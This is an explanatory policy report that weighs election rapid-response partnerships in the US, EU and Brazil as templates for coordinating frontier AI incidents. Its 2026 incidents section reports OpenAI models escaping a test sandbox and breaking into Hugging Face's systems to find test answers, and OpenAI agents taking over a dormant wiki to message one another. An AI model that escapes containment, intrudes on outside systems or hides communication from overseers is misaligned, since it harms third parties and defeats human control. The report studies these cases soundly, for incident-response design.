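# Election rapid-response partnerships as templates for AI incident coordination

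## Election rapid response and AI incident coordination

An election rapid-response partnership is a standing arrangement for finding false claims about voting and reporting them within hours to those who can act on them. Its members are usually some mix of electoral authorities, courts, online platforms, fact-checkers, academic researchers and civil society groups. Since 2018, such partnerships have appeared in the United States, the European Union and Brazil, with very different legal bases.

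AI companies and governments now have a similar coordination problem. During 2026, AI systems under test escaped their sealed environments, and some broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the testing. Developers, victims and regulators then had to work out who should tell whom, how soon, and who had the power to require anything. Aviation and nuclear energy are the usual models. Elections are a less obvious one, but they resemble the AI case because private companies hold most of the information and controls, and people disagree sharply about how far the state should be involved.

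### Why elections produced these channels

An election has a fixed date, and voters who miss it cannot vote later. A false claim about how, when or whether to vote therefore does its damage in the hours before the polls close, and a correction the next morning comes too late for anyone who stayed at home. *The Long Fuse* is the final report of the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), a coalition of four US research groups that tracked such claims in 2020. It uses "procedural interference" for falsehoods about the mechanics of voting and "participation interference" for intimidation and other attempts to put people off taking part.

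Ordinary remedies are too slow for either. A lawsuit usually takes at least weeks. A platform's general moderation queue puts a fake polling notice in line with spam and harassment complaints, and the moderator who eventually opens it may not know when the polls close in that county. It was also unclear who should take charge in the United States, where almost 10,000 state and local offices run elections. The Election Integrity Partnership noted that no federal agency had authority over election falsehoods that started inside the country.

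Unlike AI incidents, elections have fixed dates, which also makes preparation easier because everyone knows months ahead when to have staff on shift. The European Commission describes the threat of disinformation campaigns as "particularly high" during elections. The EU's Rapid Response System (RRS) opens automatically four weeks before voting day and closes one week after the vote, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections* page.

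Speed does not help against all election disinformation. After the 2024 European elections, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, wrote that disinformation mostly works by repeating the same narratives for years, through items that look trivial individually. A channel fast enough to catch a fake polling notice the same day will still miss that kind of repetition.

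### Five steps, and who holds them

All of these arrangements go through the same five steps. They differ in whom they trust with each one.

| Step | What happens | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices a claim that may be false and harmful | Electoral authority, platform, fact-checker, researcher, civil society group; often a member of the public sees it first |
| Triage | Someone sorts incoming reports by relevance, credibility and urgency | Researchers, fact-checkers or the electoral authority |
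| Notify | The claim goes to a body that can act on it | Fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups; in some countries the electoral authority or a court |
| Decide | Someone chooses to remove the content, label it, limit its spread or leave it alone | The platform, or a court or authority with legal power over it |
| Review | Someone checks afterwards what happened and whether it was right | Any of the above, though a body that made the decisions is badly placed to mark its own work |

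Much of the argument about these channels concerns whether the platform receives a flag or a removal order. A flag is a notice that particular content or an account may break the platform's rules or the law. The platform decides how to respond and may do nothing. A removal order is a binding instruction from a court or authority to take content down, with a penalty for refusal. The court or authority has already made the decision, so the platform can only comply, appeal or accept the penalty.

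The EU channel only carries flags. Platforms have not committed to any particular action in response, and the Code of Conduct on Disinformation does not let the Commission or any other authority send flags through the system. In Brazil, by contrast, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, makes the rules for them and judges disputes about them, so it can handle several steps of a response itself. The TSE's *10 innovative initiatives* describes its work in 2020, which included a network to monitor disinformation, a coalition of nine fact-checking bodies, and an out-of-court channel with WhatsApp for reporting bulk messaging.

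A flag from a government agency falls between the two. The platform is legally free to ignore it, but a company that answers to the same government on tax, competition and licensing may not feel free to. Critics call the abuse of this position jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on a private company to do what the government could not lawfully order.

In a hypothetical case, a post at 2:10 p.m. on election day tells voters in Alder County that the polls will close at 5 p.m. because of a staff shortage, when they close at 8. In the detection step, a poll worker sees the post in a neighbourhood group and sends it to the partnership. An analyst then begins triage. The post is relevant because it concerns voting. Its photograph shows a real official notice, but from another county's spring primary. (The Election Integrity Partnership found that misleading stories often took a real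 incident and changed its date or place.) A phone call to the county office confirms that the claim is false. The analyst gives the post top priority because people are sharing it quickly and its false deadline is less than three hours away.

At 2:50 the partnership flags the post to the three platforms where it is spreading and attaches the county's statement. One platform removes the post, and another adds a label with the correct hours. The third leaves it up, finding no breach of its rules because the person who posted it seems to have made an honest mistake. Under a system of flags, platforms may respond in any of these ways. If a court had ordered the post removed, the third platform would have had to take it down or face a penalty, even if the county office had given the analyst the wrong closing time.

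Review comes last and is easy to skip, because by then the election is over and everyone is tired. In its June 2026 guidelines, EDMO (2026) asks its national hubs to analyze the campaign, ideally within one or two weeks of the vote, and recommends that each hub publish a report on what it did and learned. A useful review in Alder County would record the times, who flagged the post, and why three companies each responded differently to the same false notice.

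Claims about polling hours are easy to check because a clerk can give the official answer over the phone. A claim that officials rigged the count cannot be settled in ten minutes, and flagging it becomes part of a political fight.

### Frontier AI incidents in 2026

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or in which its safeguards or security fail. This section is mainly about incidents involving frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of the day or models close to them in capability.

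On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with the standard safety filters off. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means a model forming malicious goals of its own.

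Another case began in the spring but came to light in September. OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and posted roughly 18,000 messages to one another there over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and the European Commission has since acknowledged an incident report about it without saying when the report arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Later that month, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox again, and the company paused training for the second time that year. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient.

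These cases went wrong early in the five steps. The victim detected the July breach and outsiders detected the wiki; the developer did not raise the alarm first in either case. Triage looks even harder, because the few incidents that an outsider urgently needs to hear about are mixed in with a great many others. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes by late September, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Most had caused no known real-world harm, and some came from exercises in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with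 Scott Singer as lead writer, expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California faces in putting its frontier AI law into practice.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three terms that people who discuss AI incidents often use interchangeably. The Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief in May.

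Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary and takes place whether or not an incident has occurred. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that an event meeting set criteria has happened. The law usually requires it, and information goes only from the company to the authority. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting its damage and recovering from it, done mostly in real time by the affected company's own staff.

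The July breach involved response, reporting and information sharing. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, changed its credentials and brought in outside investigators. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Hugging Face told AI providers that the safety filters on their commercial models had blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Its staff had to use a model they could run themselves instead.

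The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons not to mix the three up. If telling a competitor about a near miss can trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will tell competitors less. If a reporting law covers every anomaly, serious cases will be hard to find among the trivial ones. Deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause will produce reports that are early and wrong. And a duty to report does not create people who can respond, so a regulator may receive many reports but have no means of containing the incidents.

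These points are sensible, and they come from a body whose members would have to do the reporting. But the worry that laws will demand too many reports did not match what happened two months later. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. California said the breach fell short of its threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the same breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though future ones may not be.

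The election comparison needs care because election flags and AI incident reports go in opposite directions. An election flag goes to the company that can take the post down, so the same message informs the company and starts the response. An AI incident report goes from the company that controls the system to an authority that usually cannot control the system directly. The AI developer is also giving evidence about itself, whereas a platform reviewing a flag is judging a post that someone else wrote.

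### The rival views

Five positions run through the debate. Four grew out of elections and the last out of AI.

- Independent researchers should link the parties, gathering reports and passing the serious ones to those who can act, as the EIP did in the United States in 2020.
- Companies and civil society should work under a voluntary code with the law behind it, as in the EU, where the Code of Conduct on Disinformation now sits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.
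- A public authority should be able to give binding orders, as the TSE can in Brazil.
- Government should not send platforms requests about speech at all, because a request from a body with power over the company can do the work of an order without the legal safeguards.
- AI companies should share what they learn in confidence among themselves, as the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to do in March 2025.

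Someone could consistently hold more than one of these views. For example, they could support binding orders for a company that has lost control of an AI agent but oppose any government requests about what people post.

They disagree partly on principle, including whether the state may take part and, if so, at which step. Running a monitoring network is a smaller intervention than ordering a removal, but a critic of jawboning (informal government pressure on companies) will object well before the order. They also disagree about whether a company that receives a notice should be free to refuse, and whether the objection to government requests about speech still applies when the request concerns a runaway program rather than an opinion.

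Secrecy is also disputed. Companies talk more freely in private, and the Frontier Model Forum keeps its own channel out of mandatory reporting. But outsiders cannot check private channels, and those used for elections have consistently drawn suspicion of hidden censorship.

The answers to other questions depend on evidence. Election partnerships didn't need anyone to declare that an emergency had begun, because election dates were set in advance. An AI channel needs a person or a rule to do that, and a threshold low enough to catch another incident like the Hugging Face one without alerting everyone to each of tens of thousands of test runs. The most basic question is whether the election channels worked. If faster flagging barely changed what voters saw, there is much less reason to copy it.

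## The case for researchers as go-betweens, as tried in the United States in 2020

The argument for using researchers as go-betweens starts from a gap in the federal government's role. In 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could help election offices protect their computers, the FBI could investigate hacking and enforce election law, and the intelligence agencies could watch for foreign interference. None of them had the job of spotting and correcting false claims that Americans posted about US elections. The Election Integrity Partnership thought the First Amendment would probably have kept law enforcement away from such claims anyway. Local election officials therefore had no clearinghouse for false claims about their own polling places.

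Unlike a government, a private research group has no power to tax, license or prosecute a platform, so the platform is free, at least in principle, to ignore its flags. Researchers can also follow a rumour from one platform to the next, and one team can serve thousands of election offices that have no contacts at TikTok or Facebook.

In practice, the project had ties to the government from the start. The idea came from four students whom the Stanford Internet Observatory had funded to work as volunteer interns at CISA. They took it to the observatory's leaders early that summer, and the organisers presented it to CISA on 9 July. The coalition formed on 26 July, 100 days before the vote. Its founders saw themselves as filling a gap, but critics later saw the coalition as a proxy for a government agency. The dispute led to lawsuits and congressional inquiries before Stanford closed the observatory.

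### Four groups and a narrow brief

The other founding members were the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analytics company Graphika, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The partnership had about 120 analysts, including 38 student research assistants from Stanford. The analysts worked four-hour shifts in teams of five to 20, covering 12 hours a day for most of the autumn and up to 20 hours a day in election week. The partnership ran on good-faith agreements between people who had worked together before, and was not a legal entity. That saved time, though the partnership advised later projects in its final report to consider a more formal arrangement.

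The founders deliberately kept the scope narrow. A claim had to fall into one of four categories: procedural interference, participation interference, encouragement of fraud (such as an offer to buy votes), or "delegitimization" (using false or misleading claims to discredit the result). Analysts left out attacks on a candidate's character or actions, and political falsehoods in general.

Delegitimization, a much broader category than the other three, made up 72% of the tickets, the partnership's term for its case files. Procedural interference made up 21% and participation interference 15%, with some tickets in more than one category. Most tickets therefore concerned disputes about whether the election was honest, which are much harder to settle than a false claim about when polls close.

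The team also collected and compared the written election rules of 15 platforms so that analysts could check posts against them. The Election Integrity Partnership reported that Facebook, Twitter, TikTok, Pinterest and Nextdoor improved their rules between August and October. It counted this kind of change among its successes, but it could not know what the companies would have done without it.

### How a ticket moved

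Each ticket was a record in Jira, an ordinary help-desk program, and could cover one post, several versions of a rumour, or hundreds of links.

The partnership's members created 79% of the tickets, mostly from monitoring, in which each analyst followed a particular state or community. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that runs an information-sharing hub for state and local election offices, filed another 16%, mostly reports from election officials. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, the NAACP, Common Cause and the Democratic National Committee also filed tickets. The partnership's published list of contributors includes no Republican counterpart.

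A first-tier analyst archived the content, decided whether it was in scope, and looked for an outside assessment of it. The partnership insisted that it was not a fact-checking organisation. Its analysts relied on statements from election officials, news reports and professional fact-checks, and used techniques such as reverse image search to check whether a photograph came from another place or year. They found at least one outside source for about 42% of in-scope tickets. In the other cases, no fact-checker had reached the claim yet, nobody could verify it, or the ticket concerned incitement to violence, which cannot be fact-checked. Analysts still had to decide whether to pursue those tickets, so the partnership made more judgements of its own than its self-description suggests.

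The same analyst proposed a priority of high, medium or low, based on how risky the content was and how far it had spread. Senior analysts on the second tier then traced where the claim had started, followed it across platforms and looked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement. Managers from the four member groups made up the third tier. They could alert a platform, ask an election official for more information, monitor the ticket, commission a public post about it, or close it.

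Staff from Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok, Reddit, Nextdoor, Discord and Pinterest had access to the ticket system. An analyst or manager flagged a post by tagging the company's representative, who could then open the ticket and reply in the comments. Analysts were supposed to do this only when a post appeared to break the platform's published rules, so companies did not hear about false claims that broke no rule through this route. The partnership also watched Parler, Gab and 4chan but had no contact with the people who ran them.

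Election officials took part through the Center for Internet Security. When a ticket concerned a particular area, analysts sent the center a short summary for the relevant official, who could confirm or deny the claim. That answer helped the analysts judge whether the post broke a platform's rules.

The partnership's worked example began on 13 October 2020, when a civil society group reported a Facebook post whose well-meant advice about marks on ballots was wrong for some states. People were copying the post across Facebook, and a first-tier analyst found the same wording on other platforms. A second-tier analyst tagged Facebook and Twitter so that each could check the post against its own rules, and a manager added the Center for Internet Security so that it could warn officials elsewhere. A first-tier analyst watched the ticket until both platforms had replied, then closed it, even though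 the post might still be up.

### What the platforms did

Between 3 September and 19 November 2020, the partnership processed 639 in-scope tickets, 142 of them on election day. It tagged at least one outside organisation in 363 of the 639 tickets. The four platforms it tagged most often usually replied.

| Platform | Share of tickets answered | Tickets answered, out of those tagging it |
|---|---|---|
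| Twitter | 84% | 185 of 220 |
| Facebook | 76% | 120 of 158 |
| Google | 89% | 41 of 46 |
| TikTok | 90% | 36 of 40 |

A response meant only that the company had confirmed it was investigating. To find out what happened next, the researchers ran a program that opened all 4,832 links from the tickets on 7 December and recorded what a visitor in the United States would see. Of the links the partnership had shared with the five platforms it checked, 21% carried a label, 13% led to content that was no longer there, and 1% were behind a warning. The other 65% showed no sign of action. TikTok had the highest rate of action, with 64% of the links removed.

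These figures are rough. The program could not distinguish posts that the platform had removed from posts that their authors had deleted, or detect when a platform had quietly reduced a post's reach. The researchers also had no comparison group of similar posts that nobody had flagged. Platforms would presumably have labelled or removed some of the 35% anyway, and some of the posts had already reached most of their audience before the platforms acted.

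The companies left 65% of the links alone. This matters for the argument about censorship, because they would have acted on more of them if they had felt obliged to obey. It also limits how much the partnership can have achieved.

Platforms replied faster as election day approached. The partnership itself caused part of the early delay, because tickets sometimes waited hours or even days before anyone tagged a platform. The analysts' workload was also growing. They logged 269 tickets in the two months to 1 November and another 240 in the next three days.

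The channel seems to have been most useful where officials knew something nobody else did. The Center for Internet Security raised half of the tickets about fake official election accounts and four of the nine about phishing. In one case, an email posing as a message from a federal election agency sent Arizona voters to a copy of a state voting website, which asked for their Social Security and driver's licence numbers. An election office can recognise a fake like this immediately. Platforms were also more likely to remove phishing content and fake official accounts than any other type of content the partnership tracked.

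However, relying on reports from officials skewed the picture. Officials in some states sent many reports while officials in others sent few or none, so the number of tickets partly reflects who was in the habit of reporting. Washington, for example, was not a swing state, but it was the subject of more tickets than any state except Pennsylvania and Michigan.

### The story that the tickets missed

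The partnership's most serious admitted weakness was that it handled claims one at a time. Its analysts could deal quickly with a single post but struggled to follow a story that went quiet and then resurfaced in many places at once. They had to link related tickets by hand, which was slow and risked losing data. The partnership began sorting tickets into larger narratives only on 30 November, after monitoring had ended and nearly four weeks after the election.

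By then the narratives had merged. One of them, known as Sharpiegate, was that poll workers in conservative areas were giving voters felt-tip pens to make their ballots unreadable. Repeated attempts to debunk it failed, and hundreds of Trump supporters protested outside the recorder's office in Maricopa County, Arizona. "Stop the Steal", the movement built on the belief that Democrats had stolen the election, then used Sharpiegate as evidence, alongside stories about dead voters and discarded ballots. A platform could label every post in one ticket without changing that belief.

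The main spreaders of these stories were also hard to deal with by flagging. They were mainly partisan media outlets, influencers and politicians with verified accounts, including President Trump and his family. The Election Integrity Partnership found that removing or labelling posts sometimes reinforced the story, because believers took this as proof of a cover-up. Some users moved to Parler. Fact-checks could also draw attention to a claim that few people had seen.

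The partnership's public work may have held up better. On 26 October it described the kinds of false claims it expected on and after election day, and most of its predictions came true. It also held public briefings, which it had not originally planned. About a dozen journalists came to the first one, and 174 people attended the briefing the day after the vote. None of this needed a platform's cooperation, and anyone could see what the researchers were saying.

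The partnership thought volunteers should do this work only temporarily, and it asked the federal government to establish clear authority and roles for countering false claims about elections. But its own model was easier to defend legally because the flags came from people without government power. An agency doing the same work would face the full objection to government requests about speech.

### The companies' accord of 2024

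The coalition operated again during the 2022 midterms. In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary agreement on that year's elections at the Munich Security Conference. The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that falsely depict candidates or officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover text, such as a chatbot's written answer giving the wrong registration deadline.

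The signatories set seven goals and agreed to take eight steps "through 2024". They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, assess their models for risks, seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms and "appropriately address" it, and inform the public about their policies. Other steps dealt with consulting outside experts and educating voters. The step closest to what the partnership did in 2020 was a promise to share best practices and to explore "pathways to share best-in-class tools and/or technical signals" when incidents occurred. The companies did not commit to a common inbox, shared triage, or a deadline for answering reports. The Munich Security Conference brought them together for discussions, including one in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, but such discussions do not help an election office that needs to respond to a fake notice the same day.

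Some technical sharing followed. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, Meta reported that in May 2024 it had started labelling images made with other companies' tools when it detected "industry-shared signals". LinkedIn began showing an icon on images and videos that carried C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin and edits. Markers like these let one company act on another's information without contacting it.

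Markers address only part of the problem because they show how an image was made, not whether the claim attached to it is true. The photograph in the Alder County example showed a genuine notice from a different election, so no AI marker would have caught it. In 2020 the partnership found content taken out of its original place or time in 18% of its tickets.

Public reporting on the accord was patchy. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined three opportunities for the signatories to report on their work. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, 85% provided some information. Fewer than half supplied a progress report for the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's own questions. Across all three, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and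 TikTok were among the six that responded every time.

Even these results are generous to the companies, because the Brennan Center accepted their reports without checking them. It had little way to check, since the signatories had agreed on no common measures of progress, had not included civil society groups as participants, and had given no outsider the right to audit them. The researchers in 2020, by contrast, had kept the tickets themselves, so they could publish the unflattering fact that platforms had taken no action on 65% of the links they reported.

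OpenAI (2024) published figures on its own work three days after the US election. In the preceding month, roughly one million ChatGPT responses had sent people to CanIVote.org, an official source of voting information, and ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main candidates and President Biden. OpenAI also said it had seen no US election influence operation go viral or build a lasting audience through its models. The refusals suggest that the safeguard had some effect, but they don't measure how many deceptive images people made by rewording requests or using another company's tool.

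### OpenAI's election partnerships in 2026

For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI's named partners mostly supplied information. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported in May that the Associated Press would provide live vote counts for ChatGPT in the United States and Brazil, and that the non-profit Democracy Works would provide voting and registration details. OpenAI also briefed the national associations of secretaries of state and state election directors on cybersecurity, and offered security tools to companies that make voting systems.

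OpenAI was much vaguer about social media companies. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it said it was "happy to partner" with them if they wanted to use markers of AI origin when deciding which civic content to recommend. It named no platform that had accepted and described no joint channel for reporting incidents. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reasonably described this as a "willingness" to help.

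The markers had improved. OpenAI added SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot, to images made with its tools, and previewed a public website where anyone could check a picture for it. A platform or a journalist could therefore find out whether an image came from OpenAI without asking the company. By October, ChatGPT was also drawing scenes of election interference as cartoons, so that nobody would mistake them for photographs.

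OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center in late October, which the press called a war room. It was to stay active until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* that the center focused on preventing OpenAI's own models from going rogue and stopping people from using them against the company's terms. The center is more like the desk each platform had in 2020 to receive the partnership's flags than the partnership itself.

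An AI company can nevertheless see things that outside researchers cannot. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October. Operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Researchers reading the stories would have had trouble connecting them, whereas OpenAI could see the accounts that were producing them. But legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories, and although OpenAI could cut off the operatives' access to ChatGPT, only the outlets could correct or withdraw what they had published.

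Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content.

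## The case for a voluntary code backed by law, as tried in the European Union

The 2024 accord on AI and elections relied on promises that nobody could enforce. European officials had found the same weakness in their own voluntary code several years earlier, and they responded by keeping the promises voluntary but tying them to a law.

In the resulting system, fact-checkers and civil society groups send the flags and platforms decide on them, so no official chooses which posts come down. Platforms have a reason to take part because the Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges the largest of them to reduce the risks their services create for elections. EDMO, whose national hubs are among the flaggers, argued in its *Weekly Pulse* (2026) that providing evidence is the opposite of censorship, because it adds information. That is a fair account of what the flaggers do, but it fits the platforms less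 well, since most of the notices they received in 2024 led to removals.

### From code of practice to code of conduct

Technology companies and advertisers agreed the first version, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, in 2018. The European Commission published guidance on its shortcomings in 2021, and a year later 34 signatories presented a stronger text with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to the Commission. The measures ranged from cutting off advertising money for disinformation to giving researchers data. But each company chose which commitments to accept and faced no legal penalty for neglecting them. EDMO's *Evaluating the Revised EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in Romania* (2023) concluded that the big platforms were still slow, and sometimes reluctant, to make their best efforts.

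In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed the text as a code of conduct under the DSA, effective 1 July 2025. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA already required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to elections and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The Act gives companies some choice of steps. The Code is now a benchmark for whether signatories have done enough under Article 35, and independent auditors check every year whether they are keeping their commitments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

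A platform can still refuse to sign, but it must then satisfy the Commission in some other way. Alvarado Rincón, in *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy*, points to Recital 104 of the Act, under which the Commission may count an unjustified refusal against a platform when deciding whether it has broken the law. (Alvarado Rincón works for Democracy Reporting International, or DRI, a civil society group that is itself one of the flaggers.)

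The platforms responded to the prospect of audits by making fewer commitments. Under the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a signatory may drop a commitment if it explains why, and may leave the Code by notifying the others. According to Alvarado Rincón, platforms cut their commitments by 31% during the conversion, and cut those that supported fact-checkers by 64%. Auditors can check only the commitments that remain. The day before the new status took effect, EDMO (2025) warned that without stronger enforcement the Code could remain "performative rather than impactful".

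### How the Rapid Response System works

Sources disagree about who activates the Rapid Response System. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections* page describes the activation as automatic. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in March 2026 that the Code's 44 signatories had decided to activate it for Hungary, according to the Irish news site Gript. Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Enforcement Gap* that the Commission activates and coordinates it, although their own organisations took part. Most likely, the election calendar triggers the system and the signatories run it through their permanent Task-force, which decides by consensus. The Commission chairs the Task-force, so it does more than its official role of "logistical support" suggests.

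Only EDMO and the Code's non-platform signatories may flag content, and the flaggers are usually those who know the country and its language. Each EDMO hub is supposed to name one person or team to send notices, backed by at least three people with different kinds of expertise. Before sending a notice, flaggers should report the content through the tools available to any user. Because public authorities cannot flag, the Alder County clerk who knew the real closing time would have had to find a fact-checker to send the notice.

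Public authorities can still reach the platforms by other routes. For the 2024 European elections, Meta gave 23 national election authorities a dedicated reporting channel and connected 13 national DSA regulators to its channels for governments, according to *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Ó Fathaigh, 2024).

Under EDMO's June 2026 guidelines, a notice from one of its hubs should identify the content or account and give the reason for flagging it in neutral language, without asking the platform to take any particular action. The hub may cite someone else's fact-check but must make sure the source is reliable. Past notices have covered demonstrably false content, unlabelled political advertisements and AI-generated material, and networks of fake accounts.

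EDMO tells its hubs not to flag politicians' statements, even false ones, because it thinks rivals and journalists should answer them in public. Its scope is otherwise broad. Hubs may flag falsehoods about migration, the economy or foreign policy, whereas the US researchers in 2020 kept to claims about voting and the election result. A wider scope lets flaggers catch more of what might mislead voters, but it also draws them into ordinary political arguments, where people are more likely to suspect them of taking sides.

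Platforms don't have to take any particular action when they receive a notice. But in its opinion on the Code, the Commission said it expected swift reviews, detailed feedback and prompt follow-up, and promised to scrutinise how the system worked. Hubs also email their notices in aggregate to the whole Task-force, including the Commission team responsible, so a platform that rejects a notice knows that its regulator may be aware of it. The channel closes a week after the vote, and its meetings are not open to the public.

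### Eighteen notices in 2024

The signatories first used the system for the European Parliament elections of June 2024. EDMO counted 18 notices before the vote: seven to Meta, six to YouTube and five to TikTok. The platforms answered all of them. They removed or banned the content or accounts, fully or partly, in 12 cases, added labels in two, and combined a label with other measures in one. In the other three, they found no breach and did nothing.

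These results are not really comparable with the lower figure from the United States in 2020, when platforms had visibly acted on only 35% of the links researchers shared with them. EDMO counted notices, each of which might cover many posts or accounts, and it counted partial removals together with complete ones. The flaggers also sent very few notices for an election across 27 countries, so they may have picked the clearest cases. Nine of the 18 answers were only oral, so outsiders have no written reply to examine in those cases.

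EDMO cautioned that no major disinformation incident occurred in the last days or hours before the vote, so the system's response to one was untested. It also thought the platforms had removed too much content. EDMO prefers labels and added context unless content is illegal or threatens imminent harm, because unexplained removals invite accusations of censorship and can turn the people who spread falsehoods into "martyrs". But hubs that follow its current guidelines cannot ask for a label instead, because they must not suggest any particular action.

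### Romania, Germany and Poland

The signatories opened the system again for Romania's elections in late 2024. TikTok received 11 notices about the presidential vote and responded by banning accounts, blocking some in particular countries and removing content, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *TikTok report on Romania's presidential election*. Over roughly the same period, TikTok removed more than 5,500 pieces of election-related content on its own initiative, so the notices were a small part of its moderation of election content.

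TikTok handled 11 notices quickly, but this did not bring the platform under control. After the constitutional court annulled the first round, EFCSN (2024), a network of European fact-checkers that belongs to the Code, said disinformers appeared to have exploited TikTok extensively. The Commission opened formal DSA proceedings against the company on 17 December 2024 (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*), and they were still open in 2026 (Romania Insider, 2026, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*). Platforms may join a fast channel because of the law, but enforcement is too slow to correct a bad decision before polling day.

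Most of the published numbers for 2025 come from one flagger, Democracy Reporting International (DRI), which looked for TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates. It found 138 in Germany, 323 around Romania's repeat election and 145 in Poland. In its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the year, DRI said it had flagged 482 accounts through the system and that TikTok had removed 394, or 82%. The country totals add up to 606, and DRI does not explain the difference. Its review of five elections in 2024 and 2025 gives a similar removal rate, 79% of 735 accounts.

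Removal rates were probably this high because an account that pretends to be a party leader breaks a clear rule, and a platform can confirm that without judging whether any political claim is true. Speed mattered too, and by 18 February 2025, five days before Germany voted, TikTok had removed 112 of the accounts that DRI listed in *Scroll for a Fake*. In Poland, though, some of the fake profiles gathered hundreds of thousands of followers.

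Alvarado Rincón notes that many civil society and fact-checking groups work as flaggers without pay, which strains small organisations during elections, when they are busiest.

### Hungary's returning advertisements

*The Enforcement Gap* gives the most detailed account of what happened to flags, based on Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. Staff at Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, co-wrote it. The institute had a stake in the system because it supplied the system with monitoring data, together with the fact-checking site Lakmusz.

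This should have been an easy test. Google and Meta had stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025 rather than comply with new transparency rules, and TikTok had banned them worldwide in 2019. A flagger therefore had to prove only that an advertisement was political, not that it was false.

Four Facebook pages nevertheless ran 662 advertisements, mostly political, aimed at a single constituency with about 76,000 voters. The pages' operators remain unidentified. Two pages showed realistic AI-generated war scenes that echoed the governing Fidesz party's campaign. Another, called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), promoted a tiny opposition party and attacked Tisza, the main challenger. The small party denied any connection, and Voltsichina and colleagues infer that the aim was to split the opposition vote.

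Meta answered reports in less than a day on average, and within one to two hours on election day, but the advertisements kept returning. The page Kutyakalandok ran 121 of them for only five videos over 50 days. In 111 of 116 cases, a new copy appeared on the day the previous one ended or the day after, and at one point 17 copies of the same video were running. Meta's public advertising library does not always show whether the company stopped an advertisement or it expired, so some of the new copies may have been ordinary renewals. However, Meta classified all 121 as political, and the page was still advertising two days before the vote.

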